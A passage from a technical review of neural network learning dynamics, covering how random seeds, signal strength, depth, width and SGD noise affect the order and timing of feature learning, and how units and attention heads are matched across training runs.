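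Ren and colleagues proved that, with several neurons and features, the order follows a procedure called greedy maximum selection. For every pair of a neuron and a feature, the procedure multiplies the feature's strength by its overlap with the neuron. The pair with the largest product comes first. The procedure then removes that neuron and that feature, selects the pair with the largest remaining product, and repeats. In the example below, feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.9, and the entries are squared starting overlaps in units of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs.

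| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 6 | 10 |
| Neuron B | 8 | 3 |

The products for features 1 and 2 are 6 and 9 for neuron A, and 8 and 2.7 for neuron B. Neuron A therefore learns feature 2 first, even though feature 2 is weaker, and neuron B then learns feature 1.

Crossing out is justified because a learned feature disappears from the remaining error and stops attracting other neurons. Ben Arous and colleagues found the same procedure in their problem when the data are arrays with three or more dimensions, and call it sequential elimination. *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024) proves that it also occurs under gradient flow, and *Langevin dynamics for high-dimensional optimization* (2024) proves the same for Langevin dynamics.

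Increasing the number of inputs, d, doesn't remove this influence of the seed. In a linear network, overlaps grow exponentially, so a longer plateau makes the faster-growing feature more likely to be learned first. Here, every starting overlap shrinks by about the same factor as d increases, and the ratio between two features' learning times keeps the same distribution. For a given difference in strength, the chance that the order reverses is therefore the same however large d is.

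Ben Arous and colleagues use one estimator per hidden vector and intend each to find a different one. For three-dimensional arrays, if all the initial correlations are positive, their theorem guarantees that an estimator finds its intended vector with 90 percent probability when each signal is about 145 times as strong as the next. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so much smaller ratios may work in practice.

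The order of the training examples can also change the outcome. Competing products may differ by only a small fraction, and at the learning rates used in earlier proofs, noise from individual examples could shift a learning time by more than that difference. Ren and colleagues had to use a much lower learning rate so that the initial weights alone determine the order of learning.

### How far down the list the order holds

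If the strengths follow a power law, a_p = p^(−β), neighbouring features get closer in relative strength further down the list. When β = 1, feature 1 is twice as strong as feature 2, but feature 20 is only 5 percent stronger than feature 21. Ren and colleagues show that feature p takes about p^β·d^(I − 1)/η time to learn, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors allow neighbours to swap places in the learning order.

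We can estimate how often they do for m = 1,000 neurons and an information exponent of 4. A single squared overlap averages 1/d, but the largest of the 1,000 for each feature is typically about 12/d and varies by about 20 percent from one feature to another. If we treat these maxima as independent and ignore noise during training, we get the following chances for β = 1.

| Features compared | Ratio of strengths | Chance that the weaker comes first |
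|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 | under 1% |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 3 and 4 | 1.33 | 14% |
| 5 and 6 | 1.2 | 24% |
| 10 and 11 | 1.1 | 36% |
| 20 and 21 | 1.05 | 43% |
| 10 and 20 | 2.0 | under 1% |

Neighbouring features keep their order fairly reliably only among the first three or four. By the twentieth, the order of neighbours is almost random. Feature 10 still comes before feature 20 in nearly every run, because it is twice as strong. Two seeds would therefore agree closely on the broad order but often disagree within any short stretch of the list.

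Higher information exponents make reversals more common. With an exponent of 6, the learning time depends on the fourth power of the overlap, and the network learns feature 2 before feature 1 in about 10 percent of runs. Adding neurons makes the order more reliable, but only slowly. With a million neurons, the best squared overlap still varies by about 10 percent between features, so the reliable part of the list becomes only about twice as long.

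Two seeds can learn features in different orders and still have almost identical loss curves. Ren and colleagues show that many abrupt learning events at different times add up to a smooth power-law curve. Swapping two consecutive features of nearly equal strength hardly changes that curve.

### Random choices at a saddle

Chance can also affect the path through noise during training. Bakhtin (2007), in *Noisy heteroclinic networks*, studied systems in which paths connect one saddle to the next and a small random disturbance of size δ acts at every moment. As δ shrinks to zero, with time measured in units of ln(1/δ), the motion approaches a series of instant jumps from saddle to saddle. Kunin and colleagues cite this theorem as motivation for their account of training from very small weights.

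If the noise is small enough, the system leaves each saddle along the line with the largest growth rate, which supports the view that the order is fixed. But it can leave in either direction along that line, and noise can determine which. The two paths may lead to different saddles, and Bakhtin's theorem gives the probability of each sequence of saddles.

Some of these choices affect later ones. Suppose the system approaches a saddle along a direction that contracts at rate c and leaves along one that expands at rate μ. By the time it leaves, about δ^(c/μ) of its original displacement remains, where δ is the size of the noise. With δ = 10⁻⁶, c = 0.5 and μ = 1, this fraction is 0.001, far larger than the noise, so the system's earlier path can influence which direction it takes at the next saddle. With c = 2, the fraction is only 10⁻¹², far smaller than the noise, so the earlier path no longer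 has an influence.

The random choice doesn't always affect the function a neural network computes. In the two-weight network, u and v can leave the origin both positive or both negative, but the product uv grows towards 1 either way, so the network computes the same function. The choice can matter when flipping the signs of a unit's weights changes what the unit computes, as it generally does for ReLU units.

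Bakhtin's theorem also assumes that the growth rates at each saddle all differ, which rules out exact ties. It describes the limit of vanishing noise, and near-ties approach that limit extremely slowly, as the figure of 10⁻²¹ for a 5 percent gap suggests. The theorem requires noise in every direction and isolated saddles, but the saddles of a neural network often form continuous families because different weights can compute the same function.

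### What restores the order

The seed is most likely to decide the order when features are interchangeable, which they aren't in many tasks. If one feature is several times stronger than another, a head start large enough to reverse the order is too rare to matter in these calculations. A difference in information exponent has an even larger effect, because the gap in learning time then grows with the number of inputs.

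Wider layers also reduce the seed's influence. It shrinks quickly with width in linear networks, but only logarithmically in Ren and colleagues' setting, where each feature depends mainly on the neuron that starts closest to it.

In modular addition, widening a network can make seeds agree by leaving little order in how it learns the frequencies. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 23. Each unit settled on one frequency, and together the units covered all 11, with about 47 units per frequency. If each unit picks a frequency at random, a network with 18 units would miss two frequencies on average, while one with 512 would practically never miss any. He and colleagues showed that if squaring units represent all the frequencies equally and with balanced phases, the output for numbers x and y has its highest peak at the correct sum and smaller peaks at 2x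 and 2y. This output doesn't depend on which unit carries which frequency. Such networks should therefore compute nearly the same function from every seed, but all the frequencies grow in parallel, so there is little order to compare.

Prerequisites can determine part of the order even when the signals are equal. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₃x₄, only 6 of the 24 possible orders remain if x₁ is always learned before x₁x₂ and x₃ before x₃x₄.

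### Measuring which case applies

An average rank correlation can hide this kind of partial order. If the six remaining orders in the last example are equally likely, two seeds have an average ρ of 0.56, even though four of the six pairs of terms can come in either order. It is more informative to take each pair of features separately and measure the share of seeds in which one comes before the other. A share near 0 or 1 means that something common to all the runs separates the pair, while a share near one half suggests a tie. If ten seeds agree on a pair chosen in advance, a tie is unlikely, because ten fair coin tosses all match with probability 1/512. With hundreds of pairs, some will agree by chance, so the test needs more seeds.

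In networks whose features grow exponentially from small weights, varying the initialization scale ε is a second way to test whether two features are tied in strength. If one is stronger, the time between learning the two increases in proportion to ln(1/ε) as ε gets smaller. If they are tied, that time stays about the same.

If the features are known in advance, an experimenter can also swap the starting weights of two features and train again on the same data. If the order reverses, the initial weights determined it. If it stays the same, the difference between the signals was large enough to override them. Changing the signals instead shows how large that difference has to be. In modular addition with squaring units, one could start from one-hot inputs and gradually raise the amplitude of a single frequency. The waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the amplitude, so a 10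 percent increase should compensate for starting weights that are about 25 percent smaller. For p = 23, the share of seeds that learn this frequency first should rise from one in 11 towards all of them. Once the amplitude is high enough for the share to level off, the data determine which frequency is learned first, whatever the seed.

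## How much the timing of a stage varies when the order is fixed

Even when one feature's signal is strong enough that networks learn it first from nearly every seed, the seed still affects when they learn it. Theories that predict the same order in such cases predict different effects on the timing. The equations for very large networks give every run nearly the same learning curve, apart from a random shift at specialization. Halving the initial weights adds a fixed delay in a two-layer linear network but doubles the length of the plateau in a network of squaring units.

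The disagreement arises from how a small weight's growth rate depends on its size. If the rate doesn't depend on size, the starting value has little effect on the timing. If the rate is proportional to size, shrinking the starting value by a given factor adds a fixed delay. If the rate rises faster than in proportion to size, the weight stays close to its starting value for most of the plateau, and the delay depends strongly on that value. Adding layers that start small moves a network from the first case to the third.

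### The escape-time law

Rawal and DeWeese introduce their escape law with a chain of single weights. Suppose r of the weights start at ε, and the others start near 1 and barely move during the plateau. Call the product of these others κ. If the small weights are equal, they stay equal, and each one follows

dw/dt = κ(Γ − κw^r)·w^(r−1).

Γ is the signal, here the correlation between the input and the output. The factor w^(r−1) is the product of the other small weights. While w is small, the bracket is practically equal to Γ, and integrating from ε up to 1 gives the escape time:

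- (1 − ε)/(κΓ) for r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/(κΓ) for r = 2
- (ε^(−(r−2)) − 1)/((r − 2)κΓ) for r ≥ 3

Using 1 as the threshold ignores the slowdown as the chain approaches its target, but that slowdown lasts about equally long for all small starting weights. The table compares two starting weights, with κΓ = 1.

| Small layers r | Escape time from ε = 0.001 | Escape time from ε = 0.0005 | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
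| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 300% |

If the starting weights of two seeds of the same network differ by the same factor in both cases, an observer would call the timing of a stage repeatable with two small layers but unpredictable with four.

Smaller initial weights reduce the relative variation in timing only in the two-layer case. With r = 2, halving the starting value adds ln 2 (about 0.7) time units, which is 10 percent of the plateau at ε = 10⁻³ and 5 percent at 10⁻⁶. With r = 3, it doubles the plateau at any ε. Jacot and colleagues proved a scaling rule that extends this to full linear networks with L layers, all with small initial weights. Close to the saddle, multiplying every initial weight by a factor c leaves the shape of the path unchanged and multiplies the time along it by c^(−(L−2)). If one seed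 of a deep network takes 1.5 times as long to escape as another, it will still take about 1.5 times as long when both start from much smaller weights.

### From the chain to nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the escape time depends on ε and Γ in the same way in networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, trained by gradient flow. Here Γ is the length of the vector that lists each input's average product with the target, and the result holds only when Γ is above zero. Only the small layers count towards r, and the total depth affects only the constant factor, so a ten-layer network with two small layers still escapes in logarithmic time.

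The proof must show that such a network behaves like the chain. In a linear network, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers constant, so the small layers grow together. With a nonlinear activation function σ, this difference changes by an amount that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a hidden unit. For tanh, this is about −⅔z³, which at z = 0.1 is less than 1 percent of the unit's output. The small layers therefore stay nearly balanced until the network leaves the saddle, and the proof can track one growing signal instead of every weight.

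Rawal and DeWeese tested the law for r from 1 to 6, with 12 random initializations. For each r, they fitted one constant at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales. The median escape times agreed closely with the predictions. In a separate test with four small layers, they raised ε from 0.12 to 0.60 of the escape threshold, which shortened the escape about 35-fold. The fitted constant, which should have stayed the same, changed by less than 10 percent for each of three activation functions.

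The law also held on real images. With one constant for each r, taken from a single condition on handwritten digits, it predicted escape times for other initialization scales and for CIFAR-10 photographs. The predictions held when training used ordinary gradient descent instead of gradient flow, and when it used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few random examples.

Γ has to be the length of a sum of vectors because features of the target can cancel each other. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two equally strong features towards opposite directions, the escape slowed as Γ shrank, even though neither feature had become weaker. Across 18 conditions, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8 percent on average, compared with 38 to 49 percent for three alternatives that ignored the angles between features.

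These tests are good evidence for how the typical escape time depends on ε and Γ. They are weaker evidence about the spread between seeds, because a constant fitted to typical times includes much of the initial weights' effect. The theorem also allows the constant to depend on the random draw. It assumes that the network's initial overlap with the signal is at least some fixed multiple of ε^r. Rawal and DeWeese point out that the probability of meeting this condition doesn't change as ε shrinks; a seed that fails it at one value of ε fails it at every value.

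### When a head start beats a stronger signal in a deep chain

So far there has been only one signal. Now give two modes, with strengths s₁ > s₂, a separate chain each. For r ≥ 3, the escape time of a mode that starts at weight a is roughly

1 / ((r − 2)·s·a^(r−2)),

so the weaker mode escapes first if

a₂/a₁ > (s₁/s₂)^(1/(r−2)).

ε doesn't appear in this condition. With two small layers, a small enough ε protects the order, but with three or more, making both starting weights smaller changes nothing. The table gives the required ratio of starting weights.

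| Small layers r | 10% gap, ε = 10⁻³ | 10% gap, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 50% gap, ε = 10⁻³ | 50% gap, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 87 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose the starting weights vary by about 20 percent from seed to seed, independently for the two modes. With a 10 percent gap, a network with two small layers learns the weaker mode first in about 2 percent of runs at ε = 10⁻³ and in about one run in 100,000 at ε = 10⁻⁶. With three small layers, it learns the weaker mode first in about 37 percent of runs at either scale.

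This is a calculation on a simplified model, and it appears to contradict a known result. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that depth makes the stages of learning more distinct. They studied a linear model in which the coefficient of input i is w_i^N, where N plays the role of depth. Each coefficient σ_i has a target σ_i* and follows

dσ_i/dt = σ_i^(2−2/N)·(σ_i* − σ_i).

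This is the same chain with N equal weights, except for the units of time. Here, two coefficients count as learned in separate stages if one is nearly finished before the other has changed much. How small the initial weights must be for this to happen depends on N. For N = 2, the required starting value falls exponentially as the two targets approach each other, but for N ≥ 3 it falls only as a power of the gap between them.

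Each entry in the table, calculated from their equation, is the largest starting weight w for which the stronger coefficient is 90 percent learned before the weaker one is 10 percent learned. The weaker target is 1.

| Stronger target ÷ weaker target | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.0027 | 0.16 |
| 1.1 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.045 |

When targets are 10 percent apart, a two-layer model needs extremely small initial weights to separate the stages, while a three-layer model can separate them with initial weights that are hardly small. Gissin and colleagues conclude that staged learning is hard to see in shallow models and arises more naturally in deep ones. They also prove that the exponential requirement for N = 2 remains when ordinary gradient descent replaces gradient flow.

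The two results are compatible because Gissin and colleagues start every coefficient at the same value and ask how far apart the stages are when neither feature has a head start. With three small layers, ε = 0.001 and strengths of 1.1 and 1, modes that start equal escape at times of about 910 and 1,000. Each takes only about 2 time units to go from 10 to 90 percent learned, so the loss falls in two well-separated drops. If a different seed starts the weaker mode 20 percent higher, that mode escapes at about 830, before the stronger one at 910. The stages are then almost as distinct as before but in the opposite order. With two small layers, the same modes would escape 0.6 time units apart from equal starts, and their drops would merge. Depth therefore increases the effect on timing of any difference between the modes, whether it comes from the data or from the seed.

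### Modes that share hidden units

A real network doesn't give each mode a separate chain, and this affects the order considerably. In a full three-layer linear network, small initial weights do keep the same mode first, as Jacot and colleagues' theorem about the first escape guarantees in the limit where the initial weights approach zero.

A small example shows where the chain calculation goes wrong. Take a three-layer linear network with one unit in each hidden layer, so that both modes have to pass through the same middle weight m. Let p_i be the part of the first layer's weights that lies along mode i, and q_i the corresponding part of the last layer's. While all the weights are small,

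dp_i/dt = s_i·m·q_i and dq_i/dt = s_i·m·p_i.

The growth of m speeds up both modes equally. If we measure time by a clock that runs at speed m, the equations are those of a two-layer network, and each mode grows exponentially at its own rate s_i. While the weaker mode grows from ε to 1, the stronger one gains on it by a factor of

(1/ε)^(s₁/s₂ − 1).

For a 10 percent gap, this is 2 at ε = 10⁻³ and 4 at ε = 10⁻⁶. For a 50 percent gap, the values are 32 and 1,000, respectively. A smaller ε protects the order, much as with two layers.

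The separate chains describe a network whose modes use different hidden units in every layer. A random start never satisfies this exactly, and any part of the stronger mode that leaks into the weaker mode's units grows faster than the weaker mode there. But at ordinary scales, a factor of 2 may not be enough for the leaked part to overtake the weaker mode, so a deep network could still learn either of two nearly tied modes first. The theorem describes only the limit, and only the first mode. The chain calculation should apply more directly to architectures that keep the features apart, such as diagonal linear networks with three or more layers.

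The first escape can also have a time without any order among the features learned in it. The fully connected networks that Rawal and DeWeese studied had a single output, so the input-output correlations formed one vector, and therefore one mode, however many nonlinear features the target contained. The network's overlaps with all these features grew together, in ratios that depended on the data and the target but not on the initial weights, and measurements over ten initializations agreed. What remains of each feature after this linear part could still be learned in separate stages later, but the theory doesn't cover those stages.

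### Width makes the timing repeatable

In a wide layer, many hidden units contribute to each mode, so the randomness in their starting weights partly averages out. We can calculate the size of this effect for a two-layer linear network. Let u_i and v_i be the parts of unit i's input and output weights that lie along a mode of strength s. While both are small, u_i + v_i grows like e^(st) and u_i − v_i decays.

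Once the difference is negligible, u_i and v_i are both equal to half the sum, so the strength of the mode is

w(t) = ¼·e^(2st)·Σ(u_i(0) + v_i(0))².

The mode therefore behaves as if it had started from the value at t = 0, a sum of squared random numbers with one term for each of the H hidden units. For Gaussian weights, the standard deviation of this sum is √(2/H) times its average. The learning time depends only on the logarithm of the sum, which for large H gives a standard deviation of about

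(1/2s)·√(2/H).

The table shows the result for a single mode with s = 1 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001.

| Hidden units H | Relative spread of starting strength | Average half-learning time | Standard deviation of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 45% | 6.2 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 14% | 5.0 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 3.8 | 0.02 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the timing varies by about half a percent between seeds, so the loss curves from two seeds would be hard to tell apart. Smaller initial weights would lengthen the plateau without changing the standard deviation of the timing.

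Greater width also made the loss curves of different seeds more alike in deeper networks. Jacot and colleagues' four-layer simulations showed this in the lazy regime, in the small-weight regime and at the boundary between them. In the small-weight regime, wider networks also had longer plateaus, because the variance of the initial weights fell steeply with width. The chain formula suggests why depth still matters at a given width. If the effective starting weight varies by 1 percent, the escape time varies by about 0.14 percent with two small layers at ε = 10⁻³, but by 2 percent with four.

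Averaging reduces the variation here because all the units contribute to the same mode. When one unit or attention head outgrows the others, the plateau's length depends on the largest starting weight instead of a sum, and adding units reduces the variation much more slowly.

### Noise from the order of the examples

Two runs with identical initial weights can still differ in timing if they see the examples in a different order. Corlouer and colleagues worked out how this noise acts on each mode of a linear network. They treat stochastic gradient descent as gradient flow with random noise whose size and direction depend on the current weights. For a network with L layers, learning rate η and b examples per step, a mode with strength s grows at the average rate

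g(w) = L·w^(2−2/L)·(s − w),

leaving out a correction that the noise itself produces. For L = 2, this is the familiar 2(s − w)w. If the training labels contain no errors, the variance that the noise adds per unit of time is

D(w) = 2(η/b)·g(w)².

The noise in a mode is therefore proportional to how fast the network is learning that mode. It is tiny on the plateau, rises as the mode grows, and vanishes once the mode is fully learned. Setting the derivative of D to zero shows that the noise peaks at w = s/2 for two layers and at w = 0.6s for four. Corlouer and colleagues observed such a peak before each mode was fully learned, and its height was roughly proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size.

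Because the noise is proportional to the growth rate, it approximately shifts a mode's learning curve earlier or later in time. After time t, the typical shift is √(2ηt/b), where η is the learning rate and b is the number of examples per step. Corlouer and colleagues used η = 0.005 and b = 1 by default. With these values, a mode with s = 1 that starts at w = 10⁻⁶ in a two-layer network has a half-learning time of 6.9 and a typical shift of 0.26. Random initial weights cause about as much variation in a layer of ten hidden units.

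A shift of that size rarely changes the order of clearly different modes. In their standard task, the singular values were 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. From the same starting value, the first two modes would reach their halfway marks at times 6.9 and 9.6, and the random difference between their shifts is only about 0.4. But two modes 5 percent apart in strength would reach their halfway marks only about 0.3 time units apart, so the order of the examples could decide which comes first.

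In the experiments, stochastic gradient descent learned the modes from strongest to weakest, as gradient descent did, but took longer to learn each one. The theory doesn't explain how much longer. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent needed 200 time units to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the noise model needed 30. The correction to the growth rate doesn't explain the delay either. For a two-layer network, the correction formula predicts that a mode will move away from zero even when every weight is zero. With correct labels, every gradient is also zero at that point, so training wouldn't change the weights.

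The equations also depend on the strong assumptions that the inputs are Gaussian and whitened, every step uses fresh examples, and the weights stay aligned and balanced throughout training. Corlouer and colleagues checked alignment and balance in networks that started from ordinary random weights. Most of the unwanted mixing between modes was small, but a few mixing terms rose sharply while a mode was being learned. The imbalance between layers hardly shrank in absolute terms and became less important mainly because the weights grew. The noise still rose and fell roughly as predicted, so this pattern doesn't seem to depend on exact alignment or balance.

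Errors in the labels can shift the timing of stages and can also move a network out of the lazy regime. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a wide, single-output network that starts in that regime. Training adds a random error of size σ to the label at every step. These errors make the output weights jump back and forth, and each jump slightly shortens the corresponding unit's input weights. After a time proportional to 1/(σ²η²), where η is the learning rate, the input weights have moved far enough that the network leaves the lazy regime. A single-output network has only one mode, so the result doesn't address the order in which modes are learned. It suggests, though, that noisy labels could bring a network from a regime without clear stages into one where stages are common.

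## The same functions in the same order, carried by different neurons

Changing the seed changes which hidden units carry a feature and when the feature appears. The features can still appear in the same order, because a network's output doesn't depend on how its hidden units are numbered.

### Renumbering the units

Swapping two hidden units, along with all the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer with H units therefore has H! (1 × 2 × … × H) arrangements that compute the same function: 6 for three units and about 3.6 million for ten. In a deep network, each hidden layer can be rearranged independently, so the total number of arrangements is the product of the layers' counts.

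Gradient descent preserves this symmetry because it applies the same rule to every unit. If two networks start with the same weights in different arrangements and train on the same examples in the same order, they remain rearranged copies of each other at every step. Independent random weights make each of the H! arrangements equally likely, and the seed determines which one occurs.

Take a linear network with three hidden units and the three modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier table, now called features A, B and C. Each unit carries one feature, and every feature starts at 10⁻⁶. There are six ways to assign the features to the units.

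| Features in units 1, 2, 3 | Half-learning times of units 1, 2, 3 | ρ with the first row, by unit number |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.9, 3.6, 6.9 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1.9, 6.9, 3.6 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 3.6, 1.9, 6.9 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 3.6, 6.9, 1.9 | −0.5 |
| C, A, B | 6.9, 1.9, 3.6 | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | 6.9, 3.6, 1.9 | −1 |

All six networks have identical loss curves and learn A, then B, then C. But an experimenter who compared unit 1 in one network with unit 1 in another, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on would get an average rank correlation of zero and might conclude that the order is random.

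Permutation symmetry explains why two networks can learn the same functions in the same order with different neurons. It doesn't explain why the orders agree, because networks trained from different seeds almost never end up with the same weights in a different arrangement. That agreement needs another cause, such as signal strength or one function being a prerequisite for another.

### Linear networks don't need a neuron for each mode

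In the example, each mode had its own unit, but a linear network with random initial weights usually spreads each mode over many units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that the next layer can undo a rotation of the hidden layer, so a single neuron could represent any feature without changing the output.

For example, take two modes of strength 4 and 1 and two hidden units. If each unit carries one mode, the input weights are 2 on the first mode for unit 1, and 1 on the second mode for unit 2. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees, with a reflection, gives these weights instead:

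| | Weight on the mode of strength 4 | Weight on the mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Unit 2 | 1.41 | −0.71 |

If the output weights rotate in the same way, the product of the two layers' weights is unchanged. During training, both units grow together while the network learns the strong mode, and they separate only when it learns the weak one. The modes still appear in sequence in the network's function, but neither mode belongs to a particular neuron.

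The hidden layer can vary even more than this. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found all the weight settings that let a two-layer linear network solve a given task. Many of these settings stretch and mix the hidden layer as well as rotating it. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they constructed a perfect solution whose hidden activity, plotted as one point per item, formed the shape of an elephant. Even the similarities between items in the hidden layer can therefore be unrelated to the task.

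Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the smallest total squared weights differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layer. These leave the inner product between the hidden activities of any two inputs unchanged, so for these solutions the training data determine the whole matrix of inner products, called the representational similarity matrix. Training from very small weights ends close to such a solution because the two layers stay nearly balanced. If the balance were exact, the network's function M = W₂W₁ would determine the similarities throughout training, because W₁ᵀW₁ would be the matrix square root of MᵀM. Two runs that have learned the same modes should therefore have nearly the same similarity matrix, even if no neuron in one resembles a neuron in the other. This no longer follows when the initial weights are large.

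Nonlinear activation functions remove most of this freedom. Applying a ReLU to a mixture of two signals generally gives a different result from mixing them after the ReLU, so the next layer can't simply undo a rotation. It can still undo a reordering of the units, so it is reasonable to look for the same unit at a different position in another network.

### Matching units between runs

The safest way to compare the order in which networks learn is to record when each ability appears in their outputs. Inside the networks, one can compare subspaces, such as the plane that the two units' input weights span in the example above, or match units across networks and then compare them.

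To match units, an experimenter measures how similar each unit in one run is to each unit in the other and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In this invented example, each entry is the similarity between two units' activities on the same inputs, and each number in brackets is the step at which a unit learned its feature.

| | Run 2, unit 1 (1,500) | Run 2, unit 2 (900) | Run 2, unit 3 (6,000) |
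|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, unit 1 (400) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Run 1, unit 2 (1,100) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Run 1, unit 3 (2,600) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If we repeatedly take the largest remaining entry, we pair each unit with the unit of the same number, for a total of 2.00. The permutation with the highest total, 2.55, pairs unit 1 with unit 2, unit 2 with unit 1, and unit 3 with unit 3. Under this pairing, the runs learned their features in the same order (ρ = 1). The first pairing gives ρ = 0.5, so the matching error makes a stable order look unstable.

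For a single layer, standard algorithms find the best pairing quickly. Deep networks are harder because renumbering one layer also rearranges the weights into the next layer. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) compared two approximate methods. Weight matching looks for the permutation that brings the two networks' weights closest together, and activation matching does the same for their hidden activity.

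The error barrier tests how well two networks' neurons are matched. It is how far the error rises along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. For pairs of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the barrier was about 70 percent without matching. Applying a permutation of neurons computed at the end of training to every earlier checkpoint lowered the barrier to between 3 and 8 percent throughout training.

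This suggests that one pairing can serve for a whole run if it is computed late enough in training. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching failed to align the networks at checkpoints before about epoch 80, even though the pairing from the end of training aligned those same checkpoints. Weight matching relies on large weights, which develop late. An experimenter who recomputed the pairing at each early checkpoint could therefore wrongly conclude that features were jumping between neurons.

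Matching nine runs with different seeds to a tenth may give poor pairings among the nine. When Sharma and colleagues matched two networks to a third, the barrier between the first two remained much higher than after matching them directly, although this barrier shrank in wider networks.

Some networks may have no good pairing. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found no permutation that removed the barrier between narrow networks, and suggests that their solutions differ by more than the order of their neurons. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), two copies of a network started from identical weights and diverged after a perturbation, and weight matching didn't lower the barrier between them. Neither result rules out a better permutation that the algorithms missed.

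A one-to-one pairing can also be wrong for part of training. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* matches student units to teacher units using the permutation that gives the best total match, so the result doesn't depend on how the units are numbered. But early in specialization, several student units can align with the same teacher unit. Any one-to-one pairing then matches some of them with teacher units they don't resemble.

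### Attention heads in language models

Trott's study of 1-back attention heads, which attend to the preceding token, compares seeds without matching their heads. It covers Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size, at 16 checkpoints. Trott gave the models sentences from ten stories of about 1,000 words each, measured the share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token, and recorded the highest share in each model. This maximum doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered.

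Strong 1-back attention appeared between steps 512 and 2,000 in models of every size, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. The curves of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, it appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Trott concludes that the heads appear at a consistent time but not in a consistent location.

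In the smallest model, the same kind of head seems to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Heads within a layer are interchangeable, but changing a head's layer changes what information reaches it and which layers can use its output. These models therefore reach similar behaviour at a similar time with circuits that differ by more than permutation symmetry.

Trott's study follows a single ability, so it can show when that ability develops but not whether different abilities develop in the same order across seeds. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so seeds that develop the heads a few hundred steps apart can appear to develop them at the same time. Trott also measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

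Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied another ability in the nine seeds of the smallest model, using all 154 checkpoints. They tracked heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". In every seed, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. But the clue always comes immediately before the ambiguous word, so a plain 1-back head would also score well. The two studies may therefore partly describe the same heads, and their results shouldn't count as two stages in an order.

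Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched attention heads between training runs in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for each of the smaller ones and 5 for each of the largest. For every head, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention patterns. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Allowing matches in other layers raised the scores slightly, and the best match for a head in the middle layers was often in a neighbouring layer.

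In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than the stable heads beside them. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was much more stable than the heads, which fits the idea that different heads can add up to a similar result. But Bali and colleagues' method lets several heads share one best match, so a high score doesn't guarantee that every head has its own counterpart.

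### A tree of memories

Hidden units can also start out nearly alike and take on different roles in several steps. Thériault and Tantari (2025) studied this in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, using a network in which each hidden unit stores one prototype of the training data, called a memory. The network classifies an input by its similarity to these memories.

When the network was trained on handwritten digits, its memories developed in a branching pattern. At first they formed a few groups, all of which the network labelled as 7 or 1, the two most common digits in the data. The groups then split repeatedly until individual memories represented particular kinds of digit. Each split is a symmetry-breaking transition, in which two units that could previously swap places without any effect come to hold different memories. If the data determine the branches, the seed can still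 determine which unit follows which branch.

Thériault and Tantari also proved that duplicating units in a small trained network gives a stationary point of a larger one, as in the other architectures with interchangeable units. This point is a saddle if the network responds sharply enough to differences in similarity. They used this result to speed up training by starting with few memories and duplicating them at each saddle. Training time then grew roughly logarithmically with the number of memories instead of linearly, at similar accuracy. The speedup makes sense if a large network has few distinct memories early in training.

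When the timing experiment was repeated with ten seeds, the seed had little effect on the total training time. The order of the forks wasn't compared between seeds. The early predominance of 7 and 1 should repeat across seeds because it comes from the digit counts, but later forks between similar groups might not.

### When the assignment changes the order

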